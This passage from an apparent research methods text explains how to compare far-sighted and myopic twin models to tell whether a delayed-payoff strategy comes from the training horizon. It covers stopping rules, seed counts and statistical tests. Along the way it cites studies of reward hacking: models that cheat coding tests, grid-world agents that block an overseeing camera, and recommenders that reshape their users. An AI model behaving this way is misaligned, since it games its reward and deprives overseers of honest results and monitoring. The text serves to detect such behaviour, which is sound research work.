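where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting one. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If training raises the rate of a set-up action from 1% to 60%, and there is only one alternative, the divergence is about 2.1. But a change in writing style that adds 0.01 at each of 500 tokens comes to 5. The twin with the larger total has not necessarily changed more in the behaviour that matters. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about using this distance to prevent reward hacking, since it has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is.

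The developer should measure how far each twin has moved from the original starting model, using the same set of states for both. The distance in the training logs may be measured differently. For example, Ayoub and colleagues regularly replaced their reference model with the current one, so their penalty limited how fast a model changed but not how far it could eventually move from the original.

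*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It usually falls as a model comes to favor particular actions. In the solar-cell runs with PPO, it fell from 71.8 to 55.1 at γ = 0 but only to 71.6 at γ = 0.99, which is consistent with the lack of progress in reward. Low entropy doesn't show which actions a model favors, though, and a model can learn a new habit without becoming more predictable.

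In the same runs, the value function explained 92% to 94% of the variation in its training targets at γ = 0.99, compared with 36% to 50% at γ = 0. A developer who looked only at these figures would have thought the agents at γ = 0.99 were better trained, but their policies had hardly changed.

The most direct measure is how much reward each twin has gained since the start of training. The developer has to calculate each twin's gain with that twin's own discount factor, because the discount factor used for scoring can change which twin is ahead. Li and colleagues compared PPO trained at γ = 0.99 with another method trained for undiscounted return. On the task with deadlines, the other method did better when they scored both at γ = 1 and worse when they scored both at γ = 0.99.

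However, gains under two different objectives are not on the same scale. In a small environment, the developer can calculate the best possible return for each twin and report what fraction of the possible improvement it has made. For a language model, the best possible return is usually unknown. The developer can then only check whether each twin's own reward has stopped rising, but a strategy may still appear after a long period without it, as Invest shows.

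### Stopping at equal compute

The simplest rule is to give both twins the same amount of training. The developer can fix that amount before seeing any results, so neither twin's behaviour can influence when it stops. The comparison also shows what a developer with a given budget would get from each horizon.

The developer still has to decide what to hold equal. Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting shortened a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to primary-school mathematics problems from an average of 218 tokens to 170. If answers were that long throughout training, equal budgets would look like this:

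| Held equal | Answers without discounting | Answers with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.18 million | 1.70 million |
| Tokens | 10,000 | 12,800 | 2.18 million | 2.18 million |

If both models produce the same number of answers, the discounted model trains on 22% fewer tokens than its twin. Matching their token counts instead gives it 28% more attempts at the task, each a chance to try a set-up action and see what follows.

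The number of updates can differ too. If each update uses 100 answers, the extra attempts produce 128 updates instead of 100. If the developer collects more answers per update, the number of updates stays the same but each is less noisy.

Ayoub and colleagues corrected for the difference in data only when they thought it mattered, by giving the discounted model more attempts or the undiscounted model fewer. In some cases the discounted model matched the undiscounted one even with less data. Correcting selectively was reasonable for a study of efficiency, but in a twin comparison the developer should decide on the adjustment in advance. Otherwise, an investigator could give one twin extra training only when its results were disappointing.

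Giving one twin shorter episodes also makes it harder to tell whether both were trained equally. If one twin plays 1,000 three-step episodes and the other plays 1,000 ten-step episodes, the first takes 3,000 environment steps and the second takes 10,000. Matching the steps instead would give the first twin more than three times as many episodes, and so that many more chances to take an action available only at the start of an episode.

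For most twin comparisons, the best starting point is probably to give both twins the same number of episodes and weight updates, and to report the tokens as well. This does not ensure equal optimisation strength. In the solar-cell runs, both horizons had the same number of steps, but only one led to much learning.

### Stopping at equal performance

The alternative is to compare the twins when they are equally good at something. This avoids comparing a capable model with one that can do very little, like the undertrained agent in Heath's short run.

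The choice of score matters even more here than under the equal-compute rule, because the far-sighted twin has a built-in advantage on total reward. Farquhar and colleagues say the myopic twin's lower return is "more or less true by definition", since only the far-sighted twin trains to maximise the total.

Suppose both twins reach a total reward of 10 through ordinary skill, and the far-sighted twin then learns a delayed-payoff strategy that raises its reward to 12. If an investigator stops training each twin at 10, the far-sighted one will not yet have learned the strategy. The two models will look the same, even though the longer horizon would have produced the strategy with more training.

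Matching the twins on the score the developer cares about can cause the opposite problem. In the coding task, the far-sighted twin did worse on held-out tests once it had learned to exploit its own tests. Matching on held-out test scores could therefore pair a far-sighted twin that has fully learned the exploit with a myopic twin from early in training.

A better score would measure skill in a version of the task where the strategy cannot work. In the camera grid world, for example, the developer could test both agents with only one box. The test would still show whether an agent can push a box into the hole, but the agent would have no second box to score with. For a language model, the developer could use similar tasks without the later payoff. Such a score is less closely tied to the strategy, though training still affects it.

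Ayoub and colleagues used a form of performance matching to choose their discount factor. They picked the setting that gave the shortest answers among those that did at least as well as the undiscounted model on the training problems. This is a sensible way to find an efficient model, but the equal accuracy on the training problems came from the selection, so the results on other problems are better evidence that discounting preserves accuracy.

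### How matching can create a difference

Matching on a result of training can also make identical behaviour look different. Suppose seeds give half of all training runs a slow start and half a fast start. Runs with a fast start take a certain shortcut more often, whatever their horizon. Far-sighted training raises the score by 20 points but doesn't change how often runs take the shortcut.

| | Slow start | Fast start |
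|---|---|---|
| Score with myopic training | 50 | 70 |
| Score with far-sighted training | 70 | 90 |
| Rate of the shortcut with either kind of training | 10% | 40% |

Across all runs, both kinds of twin take the shortcut 25% of the time. But if an investigator compares only the runs that score 70, the myopic runs are those that had a fast start and the far-sighted runs are those that had a slow one. In this comparison, the myopic twins take the shortcut 40% of the time and the far-sighted twins 10%, so the longer horizon seems to have made the shortcut much rarer.

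Statisticians call this *post-treatment bias*. It arises when researchers select or adjust cases using something the treatment may have affected. The treatment is whatever the experimenter changes, here the horizon. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains the bias with the example of a civics class that makes students more interested in politics.

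Suppose the class has no effect on voting, and a researcher compares only students whose interest is low afterward. Those who took the class stayed uninterested despite it, so most of them were very unlikely to vote anyway. Those who did not take it include some whom the class would have interested, who are more likely to vote. The class therefore appears to reduce voting.

The researchers also ran a real experiment with 1,234 people recruited online. Participants read about a judge on Colorado's highest court and said how likely they would be to vote to keep her. One group also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court. The table gives the effect of this extra fact on a four-point scale.

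| Comparison | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| All participants | −0.214 |
| All participants, adjusted for how far they thought her views were from their own | −0.057 |
| Only participants who thought her views were close to their own | +0.257 |
| Only participants who thought her views were further away | −0.460 |

Only the first row gives a fair estimate of the overall effect. The extra fact made the judge seem more conservative, and so changed which participants thought her views were close to theirs. In that subgroup, the people who had read the fact were more conservative than those who had not. Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can be of any size and in either direction. They also found that in 35 of 75 experimental papers in three leading political science journals, researchers had selected or adjusted their data in this way.

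More runs do not remove the bias. In the shortcut example, a thousand runs of each kind would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 30-percentage-point gap. Comparing the twins at equal performance is therefore safest as a second analysis, after the developer has compared them at equal compute.

### A recommender measured both ways

One experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* shows how different the two views can be. It compares recommenders trained with and without population-based training, the outer loop that led learners at γ = 0 to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma test. The comparison therefore resembles one between far-sighted and myopic twins, although the recommenders don't differ in discount factor.

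The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict which article a user will click and places one article at the top of the page. Users become more interested in the type of article they see there, and those who like it come back more often. Every recommender therefore changes its users to some extent. A recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

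Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of each version with matching seeds. Every trial had 20 learners, and the version with population-based training selected among them by accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall.

The faster change could simply mean that selection produced stronger recommenders sooner, so the researchers also plotted the change in users against accuracy. The recommenders with selection had changed their users less than the others below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong recommenders picked up the hidden incentive to change their users.

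That is plausible, but accuracy is a result of training, and in this simulation a recommender can raise its accuracy by changing its users. Time could also explain part of the pattern. Recommenders with selection reach a given low accuracy sooner, when their users have had fewer steps to change. They may then stay at high accuracy for longer while the changes build up. The plot against accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a threshold at 60% than it appears.

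An investigator would have needed both views. The plot over time alone could not separate the hidden incentive from faster learning, and someone who compared the recommenders only at 50% accuracy would have concluded that selection protected the users.

### Reporting the whole training curve

A developer doesn't have to choose a single stopping point. By saving both models at regular intervals, the developer can plot the rate of the set-up action twice, once against the amount of training and once against a skill score that the strategy cannot raise. The two plots together help to narrow down the explanation:

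| At equal training | At equal skill | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted twin higher | Far-sighted twin higher | Different optimisation strength is an unlikely explanation |
| Far-sighted twin higher | No difference | The far-sighted twin may just have learned faster |
| No difference | Far-sighted twin higher | The far-sighted twin may have needed more training to reach the same skill, and picked up the action along the way |
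| No difference | No difference | There is no sign of the strategy so far |

These readings are not certain, because the second column still involves matching on a result of training. Also, the plots can compare the twins only at skill levels that both reach.

Whole curves also show when a behaviour appears. In the coding task, strong reward hacking began only after about 500 training steps, so a comparison at step 300 would have missed most of it. A gap that is still growing at the end of training suggests the final figure is too low, while a gap that opens and then closes suggests one twin was ahead only temporarily.

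If the budget allows further training, the result determines which twin should get it. When only the far-sighted twin takes the set-up action, the main worry is that the myopic twin is undertrained, so the developer should continue training it, perhaps for several times as long. If the action stays rare while the myopic twin's immediate reward levels off, undertraining becomes a much weaker explanation. When neither twin takes the action, the developer should train the far-sighted twin further, because it may not yet have learned to collect the payoff. The developer should write down both extensions and their lengths before the first run.

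## How many training runs does it take to tell a real difference from chance?

Two runs with the same horizon, settings and amount of training can end in different strategies. The seed affects which actions a model tries early on, and training then reinforces whatever worked. In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, the Q-learning agents cooperated in three of the five runs shown. Comparing one far-sighted run with one myopic run therefore can't show that the horizon caused a difference between them.

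Language models vary in this way too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small models solved coding problems and could cheat, for instance by writing their own trivial test function. They defined the onset of cheating as the first training step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. For each of eight training recipes, they ran a 4-billion-parameter model with ten seeds and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by about 45% for the most variable recipe. If an investigator stopped all runs at the same step, some models could already be cheating while others trained with identical settings were not.

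### Why the average can mislead

Suppose an investigator trains ten far-sighted models. Six learn a set-up action and take it in 95% of episodes, and the other four take it in 1%. The average is 57.4%, but none of the ten models takes the action at close to that rate. If a change to the training raises the average to 76.2%, that is probably because eight runs now learn the action instead of six, and the models that learn it may take it no more often than before.

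Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this kind of split in a language model. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained it further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times, with a different random reset each time. When questions made up 10% of the data, the models fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 models reached about that level.

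Zhao and colleagues recommend analysing the share of runs that succeed separately from how well the successful runs do. For twins, this means reporting in how many runs the twin learned the set-up action, and how often it takes that action in those runs. The investigator should fix the cut-off for "learned" in advance and publish the rate for every run, so readers can see whether the runs form two clusters.

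### Four training horizons with the same result

Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, varied the horizon and used enough seeds to see such clusters. They simulated a bricklayer's career of 49 one-year steps, in which an agent decides how hard to work each year. Hard work earns more reward immediately but damages the knee, which reduces later reward. Working gently at first is therefore a set-up action, and a desirable one here. The best schedule they could compute keeps effort low from the start.

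Agents were trained with PPO on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years, with ten seeds for each length, and all were tested on the full 49 years. For every training length, 6 to 8 of the ten agents learned the same poor schedule of full effort in the first year followed by a steady decline. The schedules learned from 13 years and from 49 years were nearly identical. The agents that learned this poor schedule finished with knee cartilage at 0.52, where 1 is undamaged, compared with 0.79 for the best schedule.

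The researchers think the agents commit themselves almost immediately. At the start of a career the knee is undamaged, so hard work brings a clear reward and little visible harm, and the first update tends to favour it. The agent then works hard more often and sees hard work rewarded more often. For a simplified problem with only two levels of effort, the researchers prove that the average first update favours hard work if the horizon is short enough. For the bricklayer, the proof covers horizons of up to about 10 years, but all four horizons they tested were longer.

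The training logs for the 49-year agents support this account. All eight agents with the poor schedule reached full first-year effort within the first 10,000 steps, about 1% of training. The other two agents ended up with much lower first-year effort, though one did so only after its reward collapsed midway through training.

Maass and Janzen also tested the explanation by starting ten agents with a bias towards low effort. Four avoided the poor schedule, compared with two before. They had decided in advance that six or more would confirm their account and three or fewer would refute it, so the result was inconclusive. Chance alone could also easily produce a difference between two and four.

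An investigator who trained only one agent at 13 years and one at 49 could have reached the wrong conclusion. If 20% of agents avoid the poor schedule at each horizon, exactly one agent will avoid it in 32% of such pairs. In half of those pairs it will be the 49-year agent, and it will seem to have learned to plan ahead because of the longer horizon.

The counts alone don't show that the horizon made no difference, because 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true share from 44% to 97%. The close match between the schedules is better evidence. Hard early work may also be the best choice for an agent that trains only on the first 13 years. The 49-year agents had a reason to start gently, but most of them didn't learn to.

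### Counting runs

When each run either learns a behaviour or does not, researchers can use Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the horizon made no difference. Suppose all three far-sighted runs show the behaviour and none of the three myopic runs do. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs show it, and two of them put all three in the same group, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers often treat a p below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

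| Far-sighted runs with the behaviour | Myopic runs with the behaviour | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.023 |
| 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.004 |

Four runs of each twin are enough if the strategy appears in every run of one twin and in no run of the other, but a less clear split takes many more. If the true rates are 70% and 20%, ten runs of each twin give a p below 0.05 only about 43% of the time, and twenty runs of each about 85% of the time. Maass and Janzen ran into this problem when they repeated their study with a simulated basketball career. The poor schedule took hold in 4 of 10 seeds in the basketball career and 8 of 10 in the bricklayer's career, a difference with a p of 0.17.

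A behaviour that never appears in a small set of training runs may still be fairly common. If its true rate is 26%, there is about a 5% chance that none of ten runs will show it. Finding no cases in ten myopic runs therefore rules out only rates above roughly 26%, at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without a case lower that limit to about 10%, and it takes 59 to get it below 5%.

Comparing the twins on many behaviours at once requires even more runs. With 20 independent behaviours, the chance that at least one gives a p below 0.05 by luck can be as high as 64%. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends correcting for this, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0025. A perfect split between the twins would miss that threshold with five runs of each and just pass with six. Another option is to use one batch of runs to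 find a suspicious behaviour and a fresh batch to test it.

If the runs don't form clusters, the investigator can compare averages, and the number of runs then depends on how much the average varies between seeds. *What Broke & Why* gives figures for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes 16 seeds per twin, a gap of 3 points takes 44, and a gap of 2 points takes about 99. These match the usual formula

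n ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gap. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 0.05 threshold.

Few published comparisons have used that many. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and concluded that a reliable median score needed 50 to 100 runs. Because few groups can do that many, they recommend reporting ranges of plausible values and whole distributions instead of single averages. An investigator looking for a large difference between twins needs fewer runs than someone trying to prove a 2-point improvement.

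### Comparing runs of the same kind

A difference between the twins means little unless we know how much two runs of the same twin differ. Suppose a far-sighted and a myopic model choose different actions in 30% of a shared set of states. If two far-sighted models trained with different seeds disagree in 28% of those states, changing the horizon had very little effect. The 75% disagreement between tandem learners needs the same kind of baseline.

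Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* how large differences due to chance can be. They trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Using another algorithm, Colas and colleagues found that five runs appeared to beat five others (p = 0.031), although all ten used the same code and settings.

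Colas and colleagues used this to check the statistical test itself. The researcher trains many runs of one kind, repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups, and counts how often the test gives a significant result. With a threshold of 0.05, that should happen 5% of the time. On their data, a common test based on resampling gave significant results about 10% of the time with small groups, so they advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

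With five runs of each twin, an investigator can test any measure of distance by comparing the division by horizon with every other way to split the runs. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If the division by horizon separates the groups more than any of the other 125 does, p is 1/126, or about 0.008.

The baseline should come from models of the same size at the same stage of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models' next-token predictions differed between seeds. The predictions quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never converged again.

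Testing one finished model many times measures the noise from sampling its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated each of nine models 20 times, changing only the sampling seed. On small mathematics benchmarks, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. More test questions or repeated sampling would reduce this noise, but wouldn't show what another training run would have learned. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. A thousand episodes from one model therefore count as one training run when we estimate the horizon's effect.

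### Using the same seeds for both twins

An investigator can also reduce the noise by training the twins in pairs, with both members of a pair sharing a seed, and looking at the difference within each pair. If a particular seed tends to raise the rate of the set-up action in both twins, that effect cancels out. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two twins' results and ρ is the correlation between results that share a seed. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing is worth as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 doubles it, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than using separate seeds.

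Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs of a simulated economy, where a learning government set taxes with or without a basic income. Over 22 pairs, the basic income appeared to lower a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for this effect, while treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed led the government towards one of a few broad tax policies, and that adding the basic income only adjusted that policy slightly.

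Pairing helps much less if the twins soon stop resembling each other. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image classifier, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and then trained both on identical data in the same order. The copies reliably ended up as different networks when the change was made at the start of training, but the same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training.

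A different horizon can change the first update, so twins that start from random weights may diverge in this way too. In reinforcement learning, the twins also soon visit different states, so the same random numbers no longer give them matching experience.

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are far more stable, so twins that start from a pretrained language model have a better chance of staying close to each other. But for some tasks, longer pretraining made the language models BERT and OLMo less stable during later training.

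*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends giving every source of randomness its own seed and using the same set of seeds for both members of a pair. The investigator can then estimate ρ from the first few pairs. If all five far-sighted runs show a yes-or-no behaviour and none of the five myopic runs does, the usual paired test gives a p-value of 0.06, compared with 0.008 from Fisher's test on independent runs. The investigator should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

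### When only one or two large runs are affordable

With one large run of each twin, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1 whatever the outcome. With two of each, the lowest possible p-value is 0.33, so evidence that the difference isn't due to chance has to come from runs that use less compute.

One way to use less compute is to repeat the comparison with a smaller model, as Monea and colleagues did in their three-seed check. Three runs give a very rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of their average, or about 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs. With ten runs, it extends about 0.7 times the standard deviation on each side.

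The variation between seeds may also change with model size. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters on the 10% mix, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the answer format consistently. Small runs can therefore suggest how often seeds disagree, but they don't replace repeating the run at full size.

Branching keeps the large model and shortens the runs. The developer trains one model part of the way, saves it, and continues several copies with different seeds, half with the long horizon and half with the short one. If a full run takes 1,000 updates, ten separate runs take 10,000, while one shared run of 700 updates followed by ten branches of 300 takes 3,700.

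The shared part of training should normally use the short horizon. The far-sighted branches then test whether the later payoff can teach the set-up action to a model that has not yet been rewarded for it. If the shared part used the long horizon, the short-sighted branches could start with the action already learned, and the experiment would instead test whether short-sighted training removes it.

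Branches from one checkpoint share all their earlier training, so if all five far-sighted branches learn the action and none of the myopic ones do, the p-value of 0.008 applies only to that checkpoint. In the bricklayer's career, most agents had committed to a schedule within the first 1% of training, so branches from a later checkpoint would all inherit the same commitment. The developer should therefore branch early, and from more than one shared run if possible. The branches must also be long enough for the behaviour to appear, which took about 500 steps in the coding task of Farquhar and colleagues.

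Resetting part of a pretrained model, as Zhao and colleagues did, produces more varied starting points than branching does. It also damages the model, and their model did not fully recover its original skill at multiple-choice questions. In a twin experiment, this damage could remove the abilities a model needs to carry out a delayed-payoff strategy.

Deng and colleagues replaced most of the large runs with a simulation. They fitted a simple model of how cheating spreads during training to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, which together used about as much computing time as three runs of the 4-billion-parameter one. The simulation predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error from using five real runs. They tested it on changes in model size, problem order, number of attempts and learning rate, but not on changes in the horizon.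 An investigator would therefore have to fit it separately to small far-sighted and small myopic runs, then check its predictions against at least one large run of each.

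## Which differences can be credited to the later payoff?

Suppose a far-sighted model takes a set-up action in 62% of episodes. To credit that behaviour to the later payoff, an investigator needs to know how often the model would take the action if the payoff had never been able to reinforce it. Nobody can observe this directly, because a model is trained only once, so the investigator has to estimate it from other training runs in which the payoff could not reinforce the action.

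*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains why this takes new training. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It slips and goes the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right finds it 70% of the time. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that can no longer learn keeps heading right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns after the change heads left, which shows that the cheese was the reason for the habit.

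A trained policy is usually fixed, like the mouse that can no longer learn, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent. They say that the frozen policy alone is generally not an agent. The nationality swap in the loan task changed the model's situation after it had learned. Training a twin changes the situation before learning, so it can show why the model acquired the behaviour.

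A language model can read in its prompt that a payoff has been removed and change its behaviour at once. That would show that it responds to what it is told about the payoff, but it could still have learned the behaviour from something other than that payoff.

### Two ways to break the link

Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to identify what training gives an agent an incentive to control. The agent has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from its action to that thing, and from there to a reward that counts for the action. They prove that ordinary training creates this incentive for all later states and rewards, while one-step training creates it only for the present ones.

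For a set-up action, the arrows lead from the action to a later state and then to the payoff. Myopic training leaves these arrows in place but ignores all later rewards. If the environment instead gives the payoff regardless of the action, training still counts later rewards, but no arrow leads from the action to that payoff.

Comparing a far-sighted twin with a myopic one measures the total effect of the horizon, which includes the effects of the later payoff, every other delayed reward, and differences in visited states, discount regularisation and optimisation strength. Changing only whether the payoff depends on the action isolates the payoff's effect. Sorting recorded episodes by whether the payoff arrived would not isolate it, because training affects which episodes reach the payoff.

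### The two-by-two design

The investigator can make both changes and train a set of models for each of the four combinations. In this invented example, each figure is the average rate of the set-up action over many runs:

| | Payoff depends on the action | Payoff arrives regardless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted training | 62% | 20% | 42 points |
| Myopic training | 9% | 7% | 2 points |
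| Difference | 53 points | 13 points | 40 points |

The twins differ by 53 points. They still differ by 13 points when the payoff arrives regardless of the action, so those 13 points come from the horizon change itself, not the payoff. The other 40 points appear only when training is far-sighted and the payoff depends on the action, so the investigator can credit them to the payoff.

The payoff should not influence the myopic twin, yet that twin's rate is 2 points higher when the payoff depends on the action. The difference could be due to chance, a leak in the training or a side effect of altering the environment. Subtracting the 2 points from 42 assumes that whatever caused them affects the far-sighted twin equally. On that assumption, the far-sighted model would take the action about 22% of the time without the payoff's influence. Without the correction, the estimate is 20%.

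These averages describe a way of training better than they describe any single model. If 62% and 20% were instead the shares of runs that learned the action, at least 42 of every 62 far-sighted models that learned it (68%) would not have done so without the payoff. The true share could be higher, because the payoff may also have prevented some runs from learning an action they would otherwise have learned.

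The design needs four times as many runs as a plain comparison to reach the same precision. Suppose runs of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the investigator trains ten of each. The plain difference of 53 points combines two averages, so its standard error is 6.7 points. The 40 points credited to the payoff combine four averages, so their standard error is 9.5, and a 95% interval runs from about 21 to 59. Reducing that standard error to 6.7 would take twenty runs in each of the four groups, or 80 in total, compared with 20 for the plain comparison.

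### What the design assumes

Giving the payoff regardless of the action should change nothing else. Giving 3 in a random 62% of episodes keeps the average payoff at the far-sighted twin's usual level, but it adds noise, which can lead a far-sighted model to learn useless actions. Giving 1.86 in every episode keeps the same average without the noise, but the model never receives the full payoff of 3.

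Another option is context swapping, a method from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that moves learners between copies of an environment. The payoff still arrives if a learner has set it up, but a different learner collects it. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating is normally worth −1/2 + γ. With swapping, it is worth −1/2 at every γ, provided no learner returns to a copy it has already influenced. The paper used swapping only with learners trained at γ = 0, so using it for far-sighted twins would be new. Swapping also requires the copies to stay similar.

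The design can also give the wrong result when an action has more than one payoff. Suppose a set-up action gives an immediate reward of −1 and later brings two separate rewards of 3 each. With no discounting, it is worth +5. If the investigator removes either later reward, the action is still worth +2, so the far-sighted twin keeps taking it. Testing the later rewards one at a time would therefore credit neither, even though together they are the whole reason for the action, since removing both lowers its worth to −1.

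If the penalty for the action is 4 instead, the action's net value is +2 with both rewards and −1 with only one. Each test would then credit the whole behaviour to a single reward, and the two results would add up to more than 100%.

Some of the remaining 13 points could also come from a payoff the investigator doesn't know about. They removed only the known payoff, so the effect of another delayed reward for the same action would look like an effect of the horizon. A large remainder is therefore a reason to keep looking for payoffs.

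Finally, the result depends on whether the investigator compares rates by subtraction or by division. Suppose the payoff raises the far-sighted rate from 20% to 40% and the myopic rate from 2% to 4%. The effect is 18 points larger in the far-sighted twin by subtraction, but the same by division, since both rates double. The choice matters little in the main example, where the myopic rate rises by a factor of 9/7. Applying that factor to the far-sighted rate would raise it from 20% to about 26%, and the investigator would attribute 36 points to the payoff instead of 40.

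### Checking the cost and the delay

A set-up action that lowers immediate reward is easier to interpret, because myopic training should discourage it. The investigator can measure this loss by saving states just before the set-up, forcing the model to take the action in some runs and skip it in others, and comparing the immediate rewards. The camera grid world is a clearer case in this respect than the trivial tests in the coding task.

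The investigator can then raise the penalty for the action and see when the model stops learning it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 that arrives three steps later is worth about 2.19 now. A far-sighted twin should still learn the action if the penalty is 2 but not if it is 2.5. A habit with another cause might also fade as the penalty rises, but there is no particular reason to expect it to disappear between 2 and 2.5.

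The payoff's delay gives a similar prediction. For an action that costs 1 and later earns 3, the table shows where training should start to favour it:

| Delay of the payoff | Discount factor must exceed | Shortest hard cut-off that includes the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 4 steps |
| 6 steps | 0.83 | 7 steps |
| 12 steps | 0.91 | 13 steps |

If the investigator delays only the payoff and the switch moves in this way, the payoff is a much better explanation than general skill or a simpler policy. The order of the switches is a fairer test than their exact positions, because training may take a very long time to find an action that is worth little. At γ = 0.7 and a delay of three steps, for example, the action is worth only 0.029.

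The camera grid world provides some evidence of this kind. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Hacking also required a longer horizon when Farquhar and colleagues enlarged the grid, but the larger grid made the intended task longer too, so that result is weaker evidence about the payoff's delay.

### Planting a strategy on purpose

When the twins show no difference, the investigator needs to know whether the comparison would have detected a strategy if there had been one. The investigator can test this by planting a harmless delayed payoff, like the one suggested earlier for checking a regularised twin. Only the far-sighted twin should learn to pursue it.

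Finding no difference is good evidence against a real strategy only if the comparison reliably finds planted ones. Suppose it finds 17 of 20 planted strategies and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no strategy. If the investigator initially put the chance of a real strategy at 30%, finding no difference lowers it to about 6%. If the comparison had found only 4 of the 20, the same result would lower the chance only to about 27%, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

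This calculation assumes that real strategies are about as easy to find as planted ones. A planted payoff that takes one obvious action would make the method look more sensitive than it is. Real strategies may be harder to find. In the auction task, for example, the far-sighted agents never settled on taking turns. Some planted payoffs should therefore require several steps. Ideally, one person plants the payoffs and another, who doesn't know what or where they are, runs the comparison.

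The investigator should also include decoy actions that reduce immediate reward and never affect later reward. If the comparison flags these as delayed-payoff strategies, its false-alarm rate is too high for the real result to be good evidence.

Planting the behaviour in the starting model, as in the test with the agent that always blocked the camera, tests whether each kind of training keeps or removes it, but does not show whether the model would have learned it in training. To test that, experimenters can plant the payoff instead.

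### Does a longer horizon always mean more of the behaviour?

A delayed-payoff strategy becomes steadily more common as the horizon grows if it involves a single loss of reward followed by a single payoff, but not in general. An investigator can't always expect the pattern that medical researchers treat as a sign of a causal link, in which a larger dose produces a larger effect.

One counterexample is a decision problem from Farquhar and colleagues in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead and −91 if it looks two steps ahead. The agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower would produce these totals. The agent would then choose the upper path when looking one step ahead (1 against −1), the lower path when looking two steps ahead (9 against −9), and the upper path again when looking all three steps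 ahead (91 against −91).

The reversal disappears with gradual discounting, because the upper path's discounted return is higher by 2 − 20γ + 200γ², which is positive at every γ. So twins made with a hard cut-off and twins made with a lower γ can respond differently to the same rewards.

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the better choice can switch as the discount factor γ rises. The investigator lists how much one choice gains or loses against the other at each delay, then counts the sign changes, ignoring zeros. The better choice can switch at most that many times.

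| Choice | Gain or loss at each delay | Sign changes | Switches as γ rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up action that costs 1 and later earns 3 | −1, 0, 0, +3 | 1 | One, at 0.69 |
| Distant jackpot in Samiei and colleagues | −10, 0, 0, 0, +200 | 1 | One, at 0.47 |
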